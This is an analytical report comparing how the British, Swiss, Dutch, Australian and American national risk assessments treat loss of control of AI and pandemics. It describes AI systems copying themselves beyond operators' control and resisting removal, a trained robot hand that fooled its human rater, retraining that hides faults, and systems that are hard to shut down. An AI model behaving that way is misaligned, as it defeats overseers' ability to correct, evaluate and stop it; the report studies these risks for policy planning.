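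The officials come closest to discussing loss of control when they remark, in their definition of the risk, that rapid advances may outpace safety measures. They also report, citing a 2023 government review, that the computing power used to train AI models doubles every three to four months. The government plans to publish a new analysis before the end of this Parliament, which could run until 2029. If computing power kept doubling at that rate for four years, which is doubtful, it would increase at least four-thousandfold before the new analysis is published.

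Officials are more direct about engineering biology, the design and construction of biological parts and organisms. They warn that cheaper tools, open-source resources, large language models and amateur biology networks have made misuse easier. Hostile actors could combine AI with biology to engineer pathogens that attack people, livestock or crops. An accidental or deliberate release could also affect whole ecosystems. Officials list several safeguards, including guidance on screening orders for synthetic DNA, new outbreak-detection systems and spending of more than £1.5 billion a year on biological security. They do not estimate how many people an engineered pathogen might kill.

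AI and biotechnology are both chronic risks without scores, but the register also covers biological risks through its entries for a pandemic, a laboratory release and a CBRN attack. AI affects the register only by making other risks worse. The 2026 guide says AI makes cyber attacks faster, more efficient and easier to launch, and departments must now provide evidence of how chronic risks, including AI, affect the acute risks they own. This could raise the score for a cyber attack or a biological attack in which people use AI, but an event in which the AI system itself is the problem still has no score.

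If an AI system copied itself to computers that its operators did not control and interfered with attempts to remove it, ministers would face a discrete event that called for an emergency response. Such an event could meet the government's definition of an acute risk. Officials have nevertheless labelled AI as a whole a chronic risk, which suits its effect on jobs. For biology, they separated the slow spread of a technology from the sudden events it might cause.

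A provisional entry for loss of control of AI would have given emergency planners something specific to prepare for. The best argument for leaving it out is the lack of evidence. A department would have to write a concrete scenario and defend a percentage for it, and with so little precedent the percentage might be little better than a guess. However, the scoring method allows for uncertainty, because each likelihood band is five times as wide as the one below and officials can attach a low confidence rating. The matrix also includes large CBRN attacks on Britain, which have no precedent either, although the comparison is imperfect because officials can at least study known weapons and known groups.

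### A second register, for AI

The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) has its own register of AI risks, which ministers have described in written answers to Parliament headed *Artificial Intelligence*. Feryal Clark (2024), then a DSIT minister, said the department set up the Central AI Risk Function in autumn 2023. The team is made up of policymakers and AI experts, and one of its main tasks is to maintain the register, which lists risks to national security, the economy and society.

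In February 2026 a parliamentary question asked whether the next National Risk Register would include scenarios in which people lose control of AI. Dan Jarvis (2026), a minister in the Cabinet Office, replied that the 2025 edition refers to AI as a chronic risk, that the *Chronic Risks Analysis* covers it, and that DSIT's register includes loss-of-control scenarios. He did not say whether the next edition would include them. The new edition, published in July, added seven risks. Defence Online (2026), a defence industry news site, lists among them interference in the democratic process, cyber attacks on data, water and police systems, and a general "digital resilience failure". The changes described in the government's guide do not include a loss-of-control scenario.

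Jarvis's answer is evidence that officials have at least written the possibility down. But the AI register has a much smaller readership. The government had planned to give more people access to it, and *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*, the UK government's response to a consultation on AI policy, promised targeted consultations on the register. When asked how many risks the register contained, DSIT (2024) gave no number but said that publication would begin in spring 2024. Neither Clark, in September 2024, nor Jarvis, in 2026, mentioned a published version.

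Without a published list, outsiders cannot check how likely DSIT thinks a loss of control is, what it thinks would happen, or which department would take charge. The government writes the National Risk Register for local emergency planners and the companies that run power and water networks, and they cannot use an unpublished list. A second question, in February, was about how DSIT defines loss of control and whether other departments share the definition. Kanishka Narayan (2026), a DSIT minister, replied that AI models might behave in unintended or unforeseen ways, and that many experts take seriously the possibility of this leading to loss of control.

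### Critics and revisions

The UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024) published pages of the classified assessment from before the epidemic, which have one entry for pandemic influenza and another for new infectious diseases. Officials expected a new disease to reach mainly travellers, their contacts and hospital staff. Covid-19 was a new disease, but it spread on the scale they had expected only from influenza. In its first report, in July 2024, the Inquiry concluded that the country had prepared for the wrong pandemic and recommended moving away from a single reasonable worst case towards a wider range of scenarios.

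The UK government defends part of the old approach, arguing in the 2025 edition that any new respiratory disease would probably resemble influenza in important ways, so a plan for influenza would overlap considerably with a plan for other respiratory diseases. But it accepts that assessments need multiple, varied scenarios. It responded formally to the Inquiry in January 2025 and later reported on its progress in its *Module 1 Implementation Update*. The pandemic entry now has variations, including a new coronavirus, a new sexually transmitted infection and an enterovirus, a type of virus that is usually mild but can damage the nervous system.

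Despite the change, the only death toll in the 2025 pandemic entry is still the 840,000 from the influenza-like scenario. In the separate entry for emerging diseases, the government still assumes that the infection does not pass easily between people and that patients show symptoms by the time they can infect others. Covid-19 often spread from people who had no symptoms yet. A planner who relied on that entry could repeat the old mistake, although the government warns in it that failing to contain the outbreak could lead to a large epidemic or a pandemic.

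In *Preparing for Extreme Risks* (2021), a House of Lords committee criticized the risk assessment system for secrecy and for concentrating on the near future. The classified assessment looked only two years ahead at the time. The assessment period for accidents and natural hazards is now five years, and the *Chronic Risks Analysis* looks further ahead. The UK government described its *National Risk Register 2023* as "more transparent than ever before" and now calls its approach "transparent by default". The public pandemic figures support those claims, but the averaged CBRN scores and the unpublished AI register do not. However, secrecy is much easier to justify for attacks than for AI malfunctions.

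In *Future Proof* (2021), the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a London think tank that works on extreme risks, called for a chief risk officer in government and more independent scrutiny of the government's risk assessments. Pat McFadden, the minister then responsible for the register, wrote in the 2025 foreword that the government had brought in outside experts to examine the classified assessments and that he now chaired a cabinet committee on resilience. But outside experts can challenge a scenario only if a risk owner has written one, so their review helps more with pandemics than with loss of control of AI.

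None of these changes gave the top impact band an upper limit or altered the rule that removes extremes. A reform that may matter more for AI has, since 2025, let officials add or change risks in the classified assessment whenever the evidence justifies it. Previously, they revised the assessment as a whole. If DSIT's loss-of-control scenarios are detailed enough, the Cabinet Office could ask the department to score one and send it to the expert panels without waiting for the next edition.

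## National risk assessments in other countries

Some other countries' national risk assessments, like Britain's, leave out the largest catastrophes. Matt Boyd and Nick Wilson, two New Zealand researchers, examined five national assessments for a March 2023 paper in the journal *Risk Analysis* and found few if any global catastrophic or existential risks in them. The closest to an exception was one sentence in Norway's assessment, which mentions that a large volcanic eruption could cool the earth by several degrees. The Norwegian officials did not discuss how this cooling would affect the rest of the world.

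A month earlier, the Center for Security Studies, a research institute at ETH Zurich, had published Kevin Kohler's *National risk assessments of cross-border risks*, which covers nine European countries and the reinsurance company Swiss Re. Kohler compared their estimates for pandemics, electricity shortages, nuclear accidents, severe space weather and volcanic eruptions. The countries face similar dangers, but their estimates of likelihood and impact differed noticeably. The five risks did not include AI or deliberate outbreaks.

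### Choices that change a ranking

Anyone who ranks national risks has to decide how many years to consider, how severe a scenario to pick and how much weight to give to future harm. They also need a rule for turning likelihood and harm into a priority. Boyd and Wilson argue that readers of a national assessment often cannot see the basis for these choices, and that the public has never approved them.

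To show how much the choices made in ranking risks matter, Boyd and Wilson invented six risks with different probabilities and consequences and ranked them by expected deaths. They varied the scenario (challenging or worst case), the period (one year or fifty) and the discount rate (zero or 3 per cent). At 3 per cent, a death fifty years from now counts for less than a quarter of a death today. The order of priority changed in seven of eight analyses. Because the risks were invented, this result shows that such choices can change a ranking, but not how often they would change a real one.

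A smaller example makes the mechanism easier to follow. Imagine a country of five million people, which is one 1,600th of the world's population, and three dangers:

- A flood has a 10 per cent chance of happening each year and kills 30 people, all in that country.
- An outbreak has a yearly chance of 0.1 per cent and kills 2,000 people in the country and the same share of people everywhere else.
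- A new technology has a 0.01 per cent chance of failing disastrously in the first year. The chance rises by another 0.01 percentage points every year as more people come to depend on it. A failure kills 10,000 people in the country and the same share elsewhere.

| Danger | Expected deaths at home, next year | Expected deaths at home, next 50 years | Expected deaths worldwide, next year |
|---|---|---|---|
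| Flood | 3 | 150 | 3 |
| Outbreak | 2 | 100 | 3,200 |
| Technology failure | 1 | 1,275 | 1,600 |

A different danger ranks first in each column. A minister who counts only deaths at home next year would fund flood defences, while one who counts deaths abroad would fund work to stop outbreaks. Over fifty years, the technology ranks first. Discounting at 3 per cent would reduce its total to about 500 and the flood's to 77. The technology would still rank first, but by a smaller margin, because most of its harm comes late.

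The longer horizon changes this order only because the technology becomes more dangerous. If all three yearly chances stayed the same, fifty years would multiply every figure by about fifty. But national assessments often exclude low-probability risks, and then the horizon matters even when the yearly chance is constant. The outbreak has a 0.1 per cent chance of happening in one year but an almost 5 per cent chance over fifty, which might be enough for an assessment to include it.

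The choice of scenario can be just as important. Suppose officials replaced the outbreak with one that was ten times less likely but killed 200,000 people in the country. Expected domestic deaths would rise from 2 to 20 a year, and the outbreak would rank above the flood even if officials kept the same time horizon and did not count deaths abroad.

Boyd and Wilson also object to the matrix many governments use to present results. When they plotted their six invented risks, B, D and F all fell in the top-right area, where the highest priorities go, although D's expected deaths were twenty times B's. The British matrix has the same weakness, since it puts water failure and a pandemic in one square. They would prefer a list ranked by expected harm, with an agreed scenario, period and discount rate. The list would separate B from D, but it could also make a guess look like a measurement. Boyd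 and Wilson accept that any chart can hide uncertainty.

### The case for adding the largest risks

Boyd and Wilson argue that ordinary government methods are enough to justify including existential risks in national risk assessments. Even if officials count only people alive today and look only one year ahead, several of these risks appear to carry more expected harm than anything the assessments commonly include. The argument does not require longtermism, the view that the interests of people in the distant future should weigh heavily in today's decisions. Boyd and Wilson think appealing to longtermism may even make officials less willing to consider the subject.

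This holds only if the probability of extinction, which nobody can measure, is high enough. In the imaginary country of five million, a yearly risk of one in 100,000 would mean 50 expected deaths a year, far more than from the flood. At one in ten million, it would mean half an expected death a year, and the flood would rank higher.

Governments already publish scores for risks they understand badly, and Kohler's comparison includes several examples. The 2015 Swiss assessment put the yearly chance of a solar storm of a certain strength at one in 80. The 2020 edition lowered this to one in 1,700 after a new mathematical analysis. For volcanic eruptions, Swiss officials gave a figure of one in 70,000, while British officials gave a range from one in 20 to one in 4. This difference is very large, though part of it may come from the countries assessing different eruptions over different periods.

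These examples show that governments apply their standard of evidence unevenly, but not that an estimate for runaway AI would be as good as one for a solar storm, because physicists can at least look for evidence of old storms in tree rings. Boyd and Wilson make a stronger argument when they say that officials cannot debate whether a risk deserves money until the assessment includes and describes it. Including a risk requires a scenario and an honest statement of what is unknown, but not a precise probability.

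Boyd and Wilson use Covid-19 as their main evidence that existing scales are too small. They cite Kohler, who says the epidemic exceeded the most severe pandemic scenario in most national assessments, although it killed fewer than 0.6 per cent of the people it infected. Only Switzerland and the Netherlands had top impact categories that roughly matched it, and even those could not have distinguished Covid-19 from something worse. Boyd and Wilson also tried the Swiss method in a workshop on how a nuclear war would affect a country not involved in it, and found the top categories seriously inadequate.

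They add that Covid-19 accounts for 95 per cent of all deaths from disasters this century. That seems slightly too high, since the three other disasters they name, at about 200,000 deaths each, would make up some 8 per cent of the total. Covid-19 would still account for more deaths than all the other disasters combined.

European guidance is already more ambitious than most national practice. The European Commission recommends that governments assess any risk whose impact could exceed 0.6 per cent of gross national income, however rare it is, and ideally look at least 25 to 35 years ahead. Boyd and Wilson conclude that every global catastrophic risk should meet this threshold, and they recommend the American Act of 2022 as a model for other countries. Governments in the European civil protection scheme must also report on important cross-border risks and on risks with a low probability and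 a high impact. In its review of the 2023 reports, the Commission noted that Covid-19 had led governments to look beyond natural hazards, particularly to health risks.

### Switzerland's 44 hazards

Switzerland has one of the most detailed published assessments. The Federal Office for Civil Protection's *What risks is Switzerland exposed to?* (2026) summarizes the fourth edition for the public. That edition covers 44 hazards and draws on 265 specialists, of whom 180 worked for federal, cantonal or local government and only 17 came from universities and other scientific bodies.

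According to the office's German-language method report, *Methode zur nationalen Risikoanalyse* (2026), the office outlines a "considerable", a "major" and an "extreme" scenario for each hazard. An extreme event is only just imaginable in Switzerland and would be catastrophic for the whole country. The major scenario has to be serious but plausible, and it is the only one the specialists assess in detail. The Swiss therefore describe a worse case than the one they score, whereas the British score their reasonable worst case.

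For accidents and natural hazards, the specialists estimate how often the scenario would happen and what it would cost, and the office expresses the result as an expected loss in francs per year. Pandemics rank first by this measure and electricity shortages second. For attacks, which have their own matrix, the specialists judge plausibility instead of probability, based on the perpetrator's intent and ability and the attack's feasibility. The specialists therefore don't have to estimate how often terrorists will release smallpox, which nobody knows, but readers cannot compare the expected loss from such an attack with the loss from a natural pandemic.

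| Point of comparison | Switzerland, 2025 edition | United Kingdom, 2026 edition |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | Once in a stated number of years; plausibility for attacks | Chance within five years, or two for attacks |
| Scenario scored | "Major", with an "extreme" version outlined | Reasonable worst case |
| Harm | Total damage in francs | Score from 0 to 5 |
| Pandemic | An unknown pathogen infects 25% of the population | Up to 50% of people develop symptoms |
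| Laboratory accident | An escaped SARS virus infects numerous people | A small outbreak |
| Deliberate biological release | Separate entries for viruses, bacteria and toxins | Combined with chemical, radiological and nuclear attacks |
| AI | No entry among the 44 hazards | A chronic risk without a score |

The separate Swiss entries for biological attacks are more useful than Britain's combined ones. They cover smallpox released at a trade fair, a letter containing anthrax spores, and ricin used to poison 200 people at a congress. Only smallpox spreads easily from person to person, a difference that a combined entry would hide. None of the summaries mentions a modified pathogen.

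Because the office measures harm in money, it could also compare extinction with a flood, although it does not. It counts each death as a loss of 7.4 million francs, so the deaths of all of Switzerland's roughly nine million residents would come to about 67 trillion. If the yearly chance of extinction were one in 10,000, the expected loss would be 6.7 billion francs a year, which would fit on a chart of the country's top ten risks that goes up to 10 billion. At one in ten million, it would be 6.7 million francs a year, too small to see on the chart. A Swiss official could therefore test Boyd and Wilson's argument with only a scenario and a range of probabilities.

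The office's brochure and web page differ on the top five risks. In the brochure's chart of expected losses, earthquakes come third, followed by people seeking protection and inland flooding. On the web page, *National risk analysis* (2026), the last three of the "Top 5" are instead a mass influx of people seeking protection, power outages and drought. The office does not explain there how it arrived at that list, and a canton that relied on it might give too little attention to earthquakes.

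AI appears in the Swiss process only as a driver of other risks. CSS's *Trendanalyse Bevölkerungsschutz 2035* (2024), which the office uses to revise its hazard catalogue and scenarios, lists "big data and artificial intelligence" as one of twelve trends, alongside urbanization and geopolitical polarization. None of the 44 hazards is the failure of an AI system or the loss of control over one.

The selection rules would allow such an entry. The office accepts hazards that have already caused serious damage and those that only have the potential to cause a disaster or an emergency, such as a radioactive bomb. In practice, recent events seem to matter more. The three hazards added in this edition were rockfall, heavy rain and gas shortages, and the office gives recent disasters, climate change and the geopolitical situation as its reasons. It also dropped the failure of data centres, which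 it considers less critical than five years ago. The office's full risk report, *Bericht zur nationalen Risikoanalyse* (2026), cites Boyd and Wilson's paper, so officials are aware of the criticism of such methods.

### The Dutch division of labour

The Netherlands relies more on outside analysts. A network of institutions, the Analistennetwerk Nationale Veiligheid, prepared the *Rijksbrede Risicoanalyse Nationale Veiligheid* (2022), a government-wide analysis of national security risks, for the country's counterterrorism and security coordinator. The network includes the public health institute RIVM, research organizations and both intelligence services, so it should be able to combine medical knowledge with secret information about possible attackers more easily than a single ministry could.

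The analysis is now four years old, but the Dutch government's *Internationale veiligheidsstrategie 2026-2030* (2026) confirms that it remains the basis for national security planning, together with a strategy that runs until 2029. The network supplemented it with *Trendanalyse Nationale Veiligheid 2024* (2024). A summary by the regional safety authority Veiligheidsregio Brabant-Noord, *Trendanalyse Nationale Veiligheid juli 2024* (2024), reports that most threats had increased. These updates matter more than the original analysis for a technology such as AI, which has changed greatly since 2022.

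Dutch officials also look further ahead in separate studies. RIVM's *Risicoscan internationale dreigingen voor de Nederlandse volksgezondheid* (2026) covers international threats to public health over the next ten years, including antimicrobial resistance and climate change. A separate study gives slow health threats a longer horizon, but they still need to be compared with the emergencies in the main analysis.

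### Australia borrows the British scale

Australia has no national risk assessment, according to *AI's national‑security risks are falling through the gaps* (2025), an article in The Strategist, the Australian Strategic Policy Institute's commentary site. The article describes an attempt to apply the British method to AI without waiting for the government. Good Ancestors, a charity that makes policy recommendations on Australia's long-term future, published the original study, *Australian AI Legislation Stress Test* by Sadler and colleagues, on 19 August 2025.

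Good Ancestors' *Horizon 2* (2025), a submission to the Australian government, sets out the questions from a survey of 64 experts in AI, public policy, cybersecurity, national security and law. The experts assessed five threats, including loss of control, defined as an AI system "escaping human control through mechanisms like self-replication or recursive self-improvement". (In recursive self-improvement, a system makes itself more capable and uses the new abilities to improve itself again.) For each threat, they estimated the chance of at least "moderate" harm in Australia within five years and how severe the harm could be, and judged whether existing government measures were adequate.

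The experts put the chance of loss of control at 10–20 per cent. Their median severity rating was "catastrophic", meaning more than 1,000 deaths, more than 2,000 casualties or over 20 billion Australian dollars in losses. More than 93 per cent considered current measures inadequate. Their top priority was the threat of AI giving people access to dangerous capabilities, such as building biological weapons or carrying out advanced cyberattacks. They gave that a 40–50 per cent chance and expected it to cause between 201 and 1,000 deaths or 2 to 20 billion dollars of damage a year.

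The Strategist concludes that losing control of AI is comparable to a pandemic in likelihood and consequence. On the British scale, both would fall in the 5–25 per cent band and have an impact of 5, but the comparison is weaker than it sounds because the 10–20 per cent is the chance of "moderate" harm or worse. In the Australian survey, "moderate" begins above nine deaths, 18 casualties or 20 million dollars in losses, so a serious computer failure could pass the threshold on cost alone. In the British register, "moderate" begins at 41 deaths.

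The British likelihood score, by contrast, is supposed to apply to the severe scenario. An Australian expert might give a 15 per cent chance to an incident that costs 20 million dollars, but only 3 per cent to one that kills more than 1,000 people. The catastrophic version would then belong one likelihood band lower than the pandemic. The top impact band also has no upper limit, which adds to the problem.

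The choice of experts may also have raised the figures. Good Ancestors campaigns for an Australian AI Act, and people who agree to assess AI threats for it are probably more worried than specialists in general. No department was responsible for the estimates or had to defend them before an official panel. The survey is therefore poor evidence of the true probability, though it is a decent record of what a group of concerned experts believed in 2025.

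The exercise by Sadler and colleagues is more useful as a test of method. The British government argues that AI is too systemic and long-lasting for the usual scores, but Sadler and colleagues divided it into five threats and asked about each one over a fixed period. According to The Strategist, the definitions and scenarios are available to security agencies that want to repeat the exercise. An agency could ask separately about incidents with 10, 1,000 and 100,000 deaths, and include experts who doubt that loss of control is possible.

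It is less clear who in Australia would do this. According to the article, existing regulators can deal with AI in medical devices and aircraft, but none is responsible for general-purpose systems. Cyber Daily's *Survey* (2026) reported in January that Australia would soon launch an AI Safety Institute, which the article had called for. Such an institute could test what AI models can do, but the government would still need a national assessment to compare their dangers with those of a pandemic or a flood.

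## The assessment that the US Congress ordered

The Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act requires officials to include even the very unlikely dangers that national registers usually leave out. Boyd and Wilson recommended the act to other countries before anyone had carried it out. The resulting study, RAND's *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment*, has a full chapter on AI and another on pandemics. But it contains few of the estimates that Congress asked for, and there is little public sign of the emergency planning that Congress wanted to follow.

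### What the Act requires

Congress assigned the assessment to the Secretary of Homeland Security and the Administrator of the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA). They must coordinate it with senior officials listed in the U.S. Code, including those from the Treasury, the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the FBI and NASA. The list omits the Director of National Intelligence, which is odd for an assessment that covers deliberate attacks, but the Secretary and the Administrator may add other officials.

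The first of the ten-yearly reports was due by 23 December 2023. Each report must contain expert estimates of the total global catastrophic and existential risk over the next 30 years, with separate estimates of likelihood and consequences. Congress also wanted estimates for each of the most worrying threats, but only "where reasonably feasible and credible", an exception that does not apply to the total. Officials must also list even very unlikely threats, explain what limits their knowledge, and forecast in words and numbers whether the risk will change much over the next ten years.

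The Act also requires the department to add an annex to each Federal Interagency Operational Plan, which sets out how federal agencies work together in an emergency. The annex must explain how the government would meet the basic needs of American civilians after a catastrophe. Under the U.S. Code, planners must assume that critical infrastructure has failed, state and local governments are overwhelmed or largely out of action, and the armed forces are fighting a war or otherwise unable to help much, all at the same time.

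Once officials finish the annex, FEMA has to test the strategy in a national exercise within a year, and the department then has another year to report to Congress. However, Congress set no deadline for the annex itself.

According to *Senate Report 117-254*, an earlier version of the bill would have had a committee carry out the assessment and then report on whether the government's plans to keep functioning were adequate for each risk. The final Act has no such committee or review. It also gives the Secretary no new authority except to coordinate the assessments and reports.

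### How the work reached RAND

FEMA and the department's Science and Technology Directorate asked the Homeland Security Operational Analysis Center, a federally funded research centre that RAND runs for the department, to carry out the assessment. RAND's newsletter *Assessing Global Catastrophic Risk* (2024) announced the report on 31 October 2024, ten months after the deadline. RAND's conclusions are not necessarily the department's, so an official who dislikes the chapter on AI can treat it as a contractor's opinion.

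Willis and colleagues covered six dangers. Congress had referred to "emerging technologies" in general, but the team assessed only two such technologies, AI and synthetic biology, and discussed synthetic biology as a possible cause of pandemics. The choice is understandable for a first attempt, but the assessment falls short of the comprehensive list of threats that the Act calls for.

### Pathways and four kinds of harm

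The team searched several research databases with set keywords and summarized what it found. For each danger, it began with "pathways", accounts of how natural and human processes might combine to cause a catastrophe. It then considered four categories of consequence:

- **Mortality** is the rough number of deaths within a few years. The bands are millions or fewer, tens of millions, hundreds of millions, and billions or more.
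- **Ecosystem instability** is damage to the natural systems that people depend on.
- **Societal instability** is disruption of economies and governments.
- **Reduced human capability** is the loss of things such as bodily health, ties with other people and control over one's surroundings. The authors took this idea from the philosopher Martha Nussbaum.

RAND's mortality scale puts Covid-19 and the 1918 influenza in different bands, while Britain's would put both in its top band. Neither scale's top band has an upper limit, so a disaster that killed two billion people would be in the same band as human extinction.

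For the other three categories, the authors consider how intense the damage is, how far it spreads and how long it lasts. They look beyond deaths because a disaster could kill relatively few people and still bring organized society to a halt. Looking beyond deaths matters most for AI, but the authors chose not to define reduced human capability precisely. The method therefore would not settle a disagreement between two analysts about whether people had lost anything in a society that left most of its decisions to AI.

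The assessment is also limited to direct effects. An asteroid's direct effects are easy to identify, but AI, according to the assessment, has no physical effect of its own and does its damage through other things, such as weapons, markets or power grids. A method that concentrates on direct effects is therefore likely to miss much of the harm from AI.

### Why the authors did not lead with probabilities

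Willis and colleagues expected readers to look for probabilities but did not make them the main result. They argue that the evidence is too sparse, because an AI catastrophe has no precedent, supereruptions are rare and ancient, and scientists poorly understand the processes behind extreme climate change. They add that asking experts for estimates would not solve this, since nobody could have much confidence in the answers.

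They also argued that the six dangers are too different to compare in this way. Asteroids and supervolcanoes devastated life on Earth long before there were people. Humans have lived with pandemics, climate change and nuclear weapons for decades or centuries, while advanced AI is new. They thought reducing each danger to a probability would hide more information than it revealed. They preferred causal accounts, which some researchers call "storylines", because these can show which steps scientists understand and where somebody could intervene.

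A government with a limited budget still has to choose between dangers, and its choices imply probabilities. Suppose one programme would halve the yearly chance of a catastrophe that kills 200 million people, and another, at the same cost, would reliably save ten lives a year. The first saves more lives on average if the yearly chance of the catastrophe is above one in ten million. An official who wants to save as many lives as possible but chooses the second is acting as though the chance is lower than that or the first programme would not work.

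One could reply that this official needs only to decide which side of a threshold the risk falls on, not to publish an exact figure. A storyline would also help the official judge whether the programme would work, which is the other half of the decision. These are good points, and some measures, such as spare hospital capacity, are worth having across a wide range of probabilities. But the official still has to judge the likelihood, and if the experts don't offer a range, someone who knows less will probably assume one without writing it down.

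The assessment includes many judgements of likelihood. It gives figures for asteroids and supereruptions, puts the chance of more than 4°C of warming this century below 1 per cent, and reports that estimates of nuclear war this century run from negligible to more than 80 per cent. A range that wide is little help in setting a budget, but it shows how far experts disagree. The summary gives no similar range for AI and no figure for the total risk, only the judgement that the total has been rising and will probably continue to rise. The team's list of its tasks omits an estimate of total risk, although Congress had asked for one without exceptions.

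Another reason for the reluctance may be that ranking dangers by expected loss fits utilitarianism, the theory that the right action is the one that produces the most overall benefit. The assessment's framework was meant to be acceptable to people with other ethical views too, including those who put present injustices ahead of unlikely catastrophes. That is a reasonable aim for a government report, but publishing a probability does not commit anyone to a view about what to do with it. The sparse evidence is a good reason not to give a single number for AI, but a weaker reason not to give a range.

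### AI and pandemics side by side

The common format makes the chapters on AI and pandemics easy to compare.

| Question | AI | Pandemics |
|---|---|---|
| Main consequences | Worsens nuclear, pandemic and climate risks; could destabilize society and disempower people | Death and illness, followed by social and economic disruption |
| Likelihood | Deeply uncertain; depends partly on human decisions | Rising because of human behaviour, though science may reduce the severity |
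| Quality of evidence | Little data and little rigorous modelling | Strong for more natural pandemics; scant for laboratory accidents and engineered pathogens |
| Next ten years | Risk grows as AI becomes more capable and more common, but by an unknown amount | Risk of all three kinds grows; natural pandemics remain the largest |
| Ways to prevent it | Build safe systems; pause development until safety protocols exist | Reduce risky activities; vaccinate against the likeliest diseases |
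| Ways to interrupt it | Human oversight, monitoring, and the ability to undo changes | Address habitat loss, unsafe experiments and misuse of technology |
| Ways to reduce the harm | No separate entry | Preparedness, and more public confidence in the institutions responsible |
| Response and recovery | Not applicable | Faster development of vaccines and treatments; better communication |

A study that a government department commissioned in 2023 lists a pause in AI development as an option to consider, but does not include it among its recommendations.

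### How AI could make other dangers worse

The assessment compares AI to petrol on a fire and describes five ways it could make a catastrophe more likely. AI could give dangerous information to people who want to do harm. Its designers might specify its goals badly. It might fail in conditions unlike those in its training, and an attacker might manipulate it. Its errors can also be hard to find and correct.

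A badly specified goal can lead a system to learn the wrong behaviour. In a 2017 experiment, Paul Christiano and colleagues trained a robot hand to grasp a ball, with a human observer rewarding it for success. The hand learned to hover between the camera and the ball, which looked like a grasp to the observer and earned the same reward. Such behaviour may be difficult to correct, because some research suggests that retraining a system can conceal a fault instead of removing it.

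The assessment rates it least likely that an AI system would start a nuclear war by firing a weapon that no human meant to use. A more likely path, according to the assessment, is that a system advising a leader wrongly reports an incoming attack and the leader retaliates. Either could happen with existing or near-future systems, without a superintelligence.

These mechanisms are plausible, but most of the examples behind them are small. They include misidentified faces, invented court cases and a faulty trading program that cost the American firm Knight Capital 440 million dollars in one day in 2012. None shows how an error would grow into a global catastrophe, or how often that would happen. This is why the assessment calls the likelihood deeply uncertain, which seems right.

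The assessment makes two claims about the likelihood of an AI catastrophe that are hard to reconcile. It first states that there is "simply inadequate evidence" that AI would lead to global catastrophic risks within the assessment period. A hurried reader could easily take this to mean that such a catastrophe is unlikely, although the assessment warns elsewhere that low confidence does not imply low probability. A few pages later, it states that AI is about as likely to be used in ways that cause a global environmental catastrophe as humans are to cause one, and that this likelihood "seems high as it is". It offers no calculation for that claim.

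### What the evidence on pandemics covers

The evidence that natural pandemics will become more common is fairly good. New infectious diseases emerged more than four times as often in 2004 as in 1940, and the main causes, such as travel, the loss of wildlife habitat and a warming climate, persist. The assessment projects that natural pandemics will become two to four times as frequent by 2100. A pandemic like Covid-19 would then occur every 25 to 50 years instead of once a century.

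This estimate contains most of what Congress asked for. If the higher rates applied from now on, the chance of at least one such pandemic in 30 years would be about 45 to 70 per cent. This figure is rough, because the baseline of one pandemic a century is based on the single interval between 1918 and Covid-19, but it would still have been more informative to Congress than the statement that the risk is increasing.

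The evidence on how often pandemics happen is stronger than the evidence on how bad they could become. To explore their possible severity, the assessment considers several hypothetical cases. If a disease infected as many people as Covid-19 had by September 2023 but killed 2 per cent of them, about 15 million would die. If it infected a quarter of the world and killed 10 per cent of them, 200 million would die. According to the assessment, this would probably not threaten human existence. An outbreak as deadly as the early years of the sixth-century plague of Justinian would kill 2 to 2.5 billion of the ten billion people expected in 2050, though modern medicine makes a repeat less likely.

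None of these cases comes close to extinction, but the numbers are illustrative and were not derived from a worst plausible pathogen. British planners assume that half the population falls ill, twice the share in the 200 million case. The assessment also quotes a warning that very high fatality, very wide spread and resistance to treatment each exist in separate diseases, although no known disease combines all three.

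The chapter's claims about deliberate attacks are cautious. It lists five steps in a biological attack: acquiring a pathogen, processing it, turning it into a weapon, planning the attack and releasing the pathogen. Failure at any step would probably prevent an effective attack. The list comes from earlier work by Daniel Gerstein, one of the two researchers assigned to pandemics, whose other publications also support several of the chapter's arguments. The list may still be right, but it is less independent than the literature review might suggest.

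According to the assessment, an attacker could probably infect people in the area of the release but might not be able to start a pandemic. Scientists cannot yet reliably predict how changes to a virus's genes will affect its behaviour, and the virus would continue to change as it spread. As one example, the assessment cites an experiment in which researchers made a form of H5N1 bird flu that passed between ferrets through the air. The new virus no longer killed the animals, and the assessment concludes that it had become less dangerous as it became more contagious. But seven of its eight gene segments came from the relatively mild 2009 pandemic influenza, which could also explain the result, and one such experiment cannot show that contagious viruses have to be mild.

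Another of the assessment's examples is wrong. It says that the viruses behind SARS, MERS and Covid-19 have genomes that are about 96 per cent alike, and it uses the differences between the diseases to show that small genetic changes can have large effects. The Covid-19 virus shares roughly 80 per cent of its genome with the SARS virus and only about half with the MERS virus. The assessment also says that MERS has not been shown to spread between people, although a single traveller started an outbreak of more than 180 cases in South Korea in 2015. The general point about unpredictability may well be correct, but it needs better support.

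The risk of an engineered pandemic depends heavily on the period considered. The assessment considers it unlikely that the risk of a deliberate pandemic will exceed that of a natural one over the next decade. It expects scientists to overcome many, if not most, of the technical obstacles within about 30 years, and its chart of relative risk shows the two risks becoming roughly equal by 2100. Congress asked about the next 30 years, so the ten-year judgement answers only part of its question.

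Laboratory accidents rank lowest on the same chart, partly because the assessment assumes that safety measures will reduce the danger. It cites a study that found 71 accidental or deliberate exposures to highly infectious pathogens between 1975 and 2016, and notes that the number of laboratories is growing. The low ranking assumes that safety will keep up with that growth, which is uncertain.

### No recovery measures for AI

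The assessment's clearest difference between AI and pandemics is in the last row of the table, where Willis and colleagues mark response and recovery as not applicable to AI because the possible pathways and outcomes are too uncertain. But they describe several pathways, and planners could prepare for some of the outcomes without knowing the cause. To illustrate their method, they use a solar storm that disables the electricity grid, and suggest stockpiles of food, spare transformers and small local grids. These measures would be just as useful if a faulty AI system had caused the power cut.

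The assessment also recommends keeping the ability to modify AI systems or return them to an earlier version after something goes wrong, which is a recovery measure even though it appears under another heading. It warns that a misbehaving system might be difficult to shut down, much as early computer worms could copy themselves faster than people could delete them. An emergency planner would want to know how hospitals or water companies would operate without such a system, but "Not applicable" doesn't prompt that question.

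This gap is a particular problem because the Act's main practical requirement is a response strategy. The annex must address failures of power, water and communications from any cause, so it could cover some AI disasters without mentioning AI. It would help less with a gradual loss of human control, because the infrastructure might keep working.

### Evidence and geographic extent

A chart in the assessment shows thirteen examples of the six dangers. One axis shows the quality of the evidence, from low to high, and the other shows whether the consequences would be regional or global. AI appears twice, once as "unaligned artificial general intelligence", whose goals would conflict with those of people, and once for its effects on existing risks. Pandemics also appear twice, as intentional and natural, but laboratory accidents have no entry of their own.

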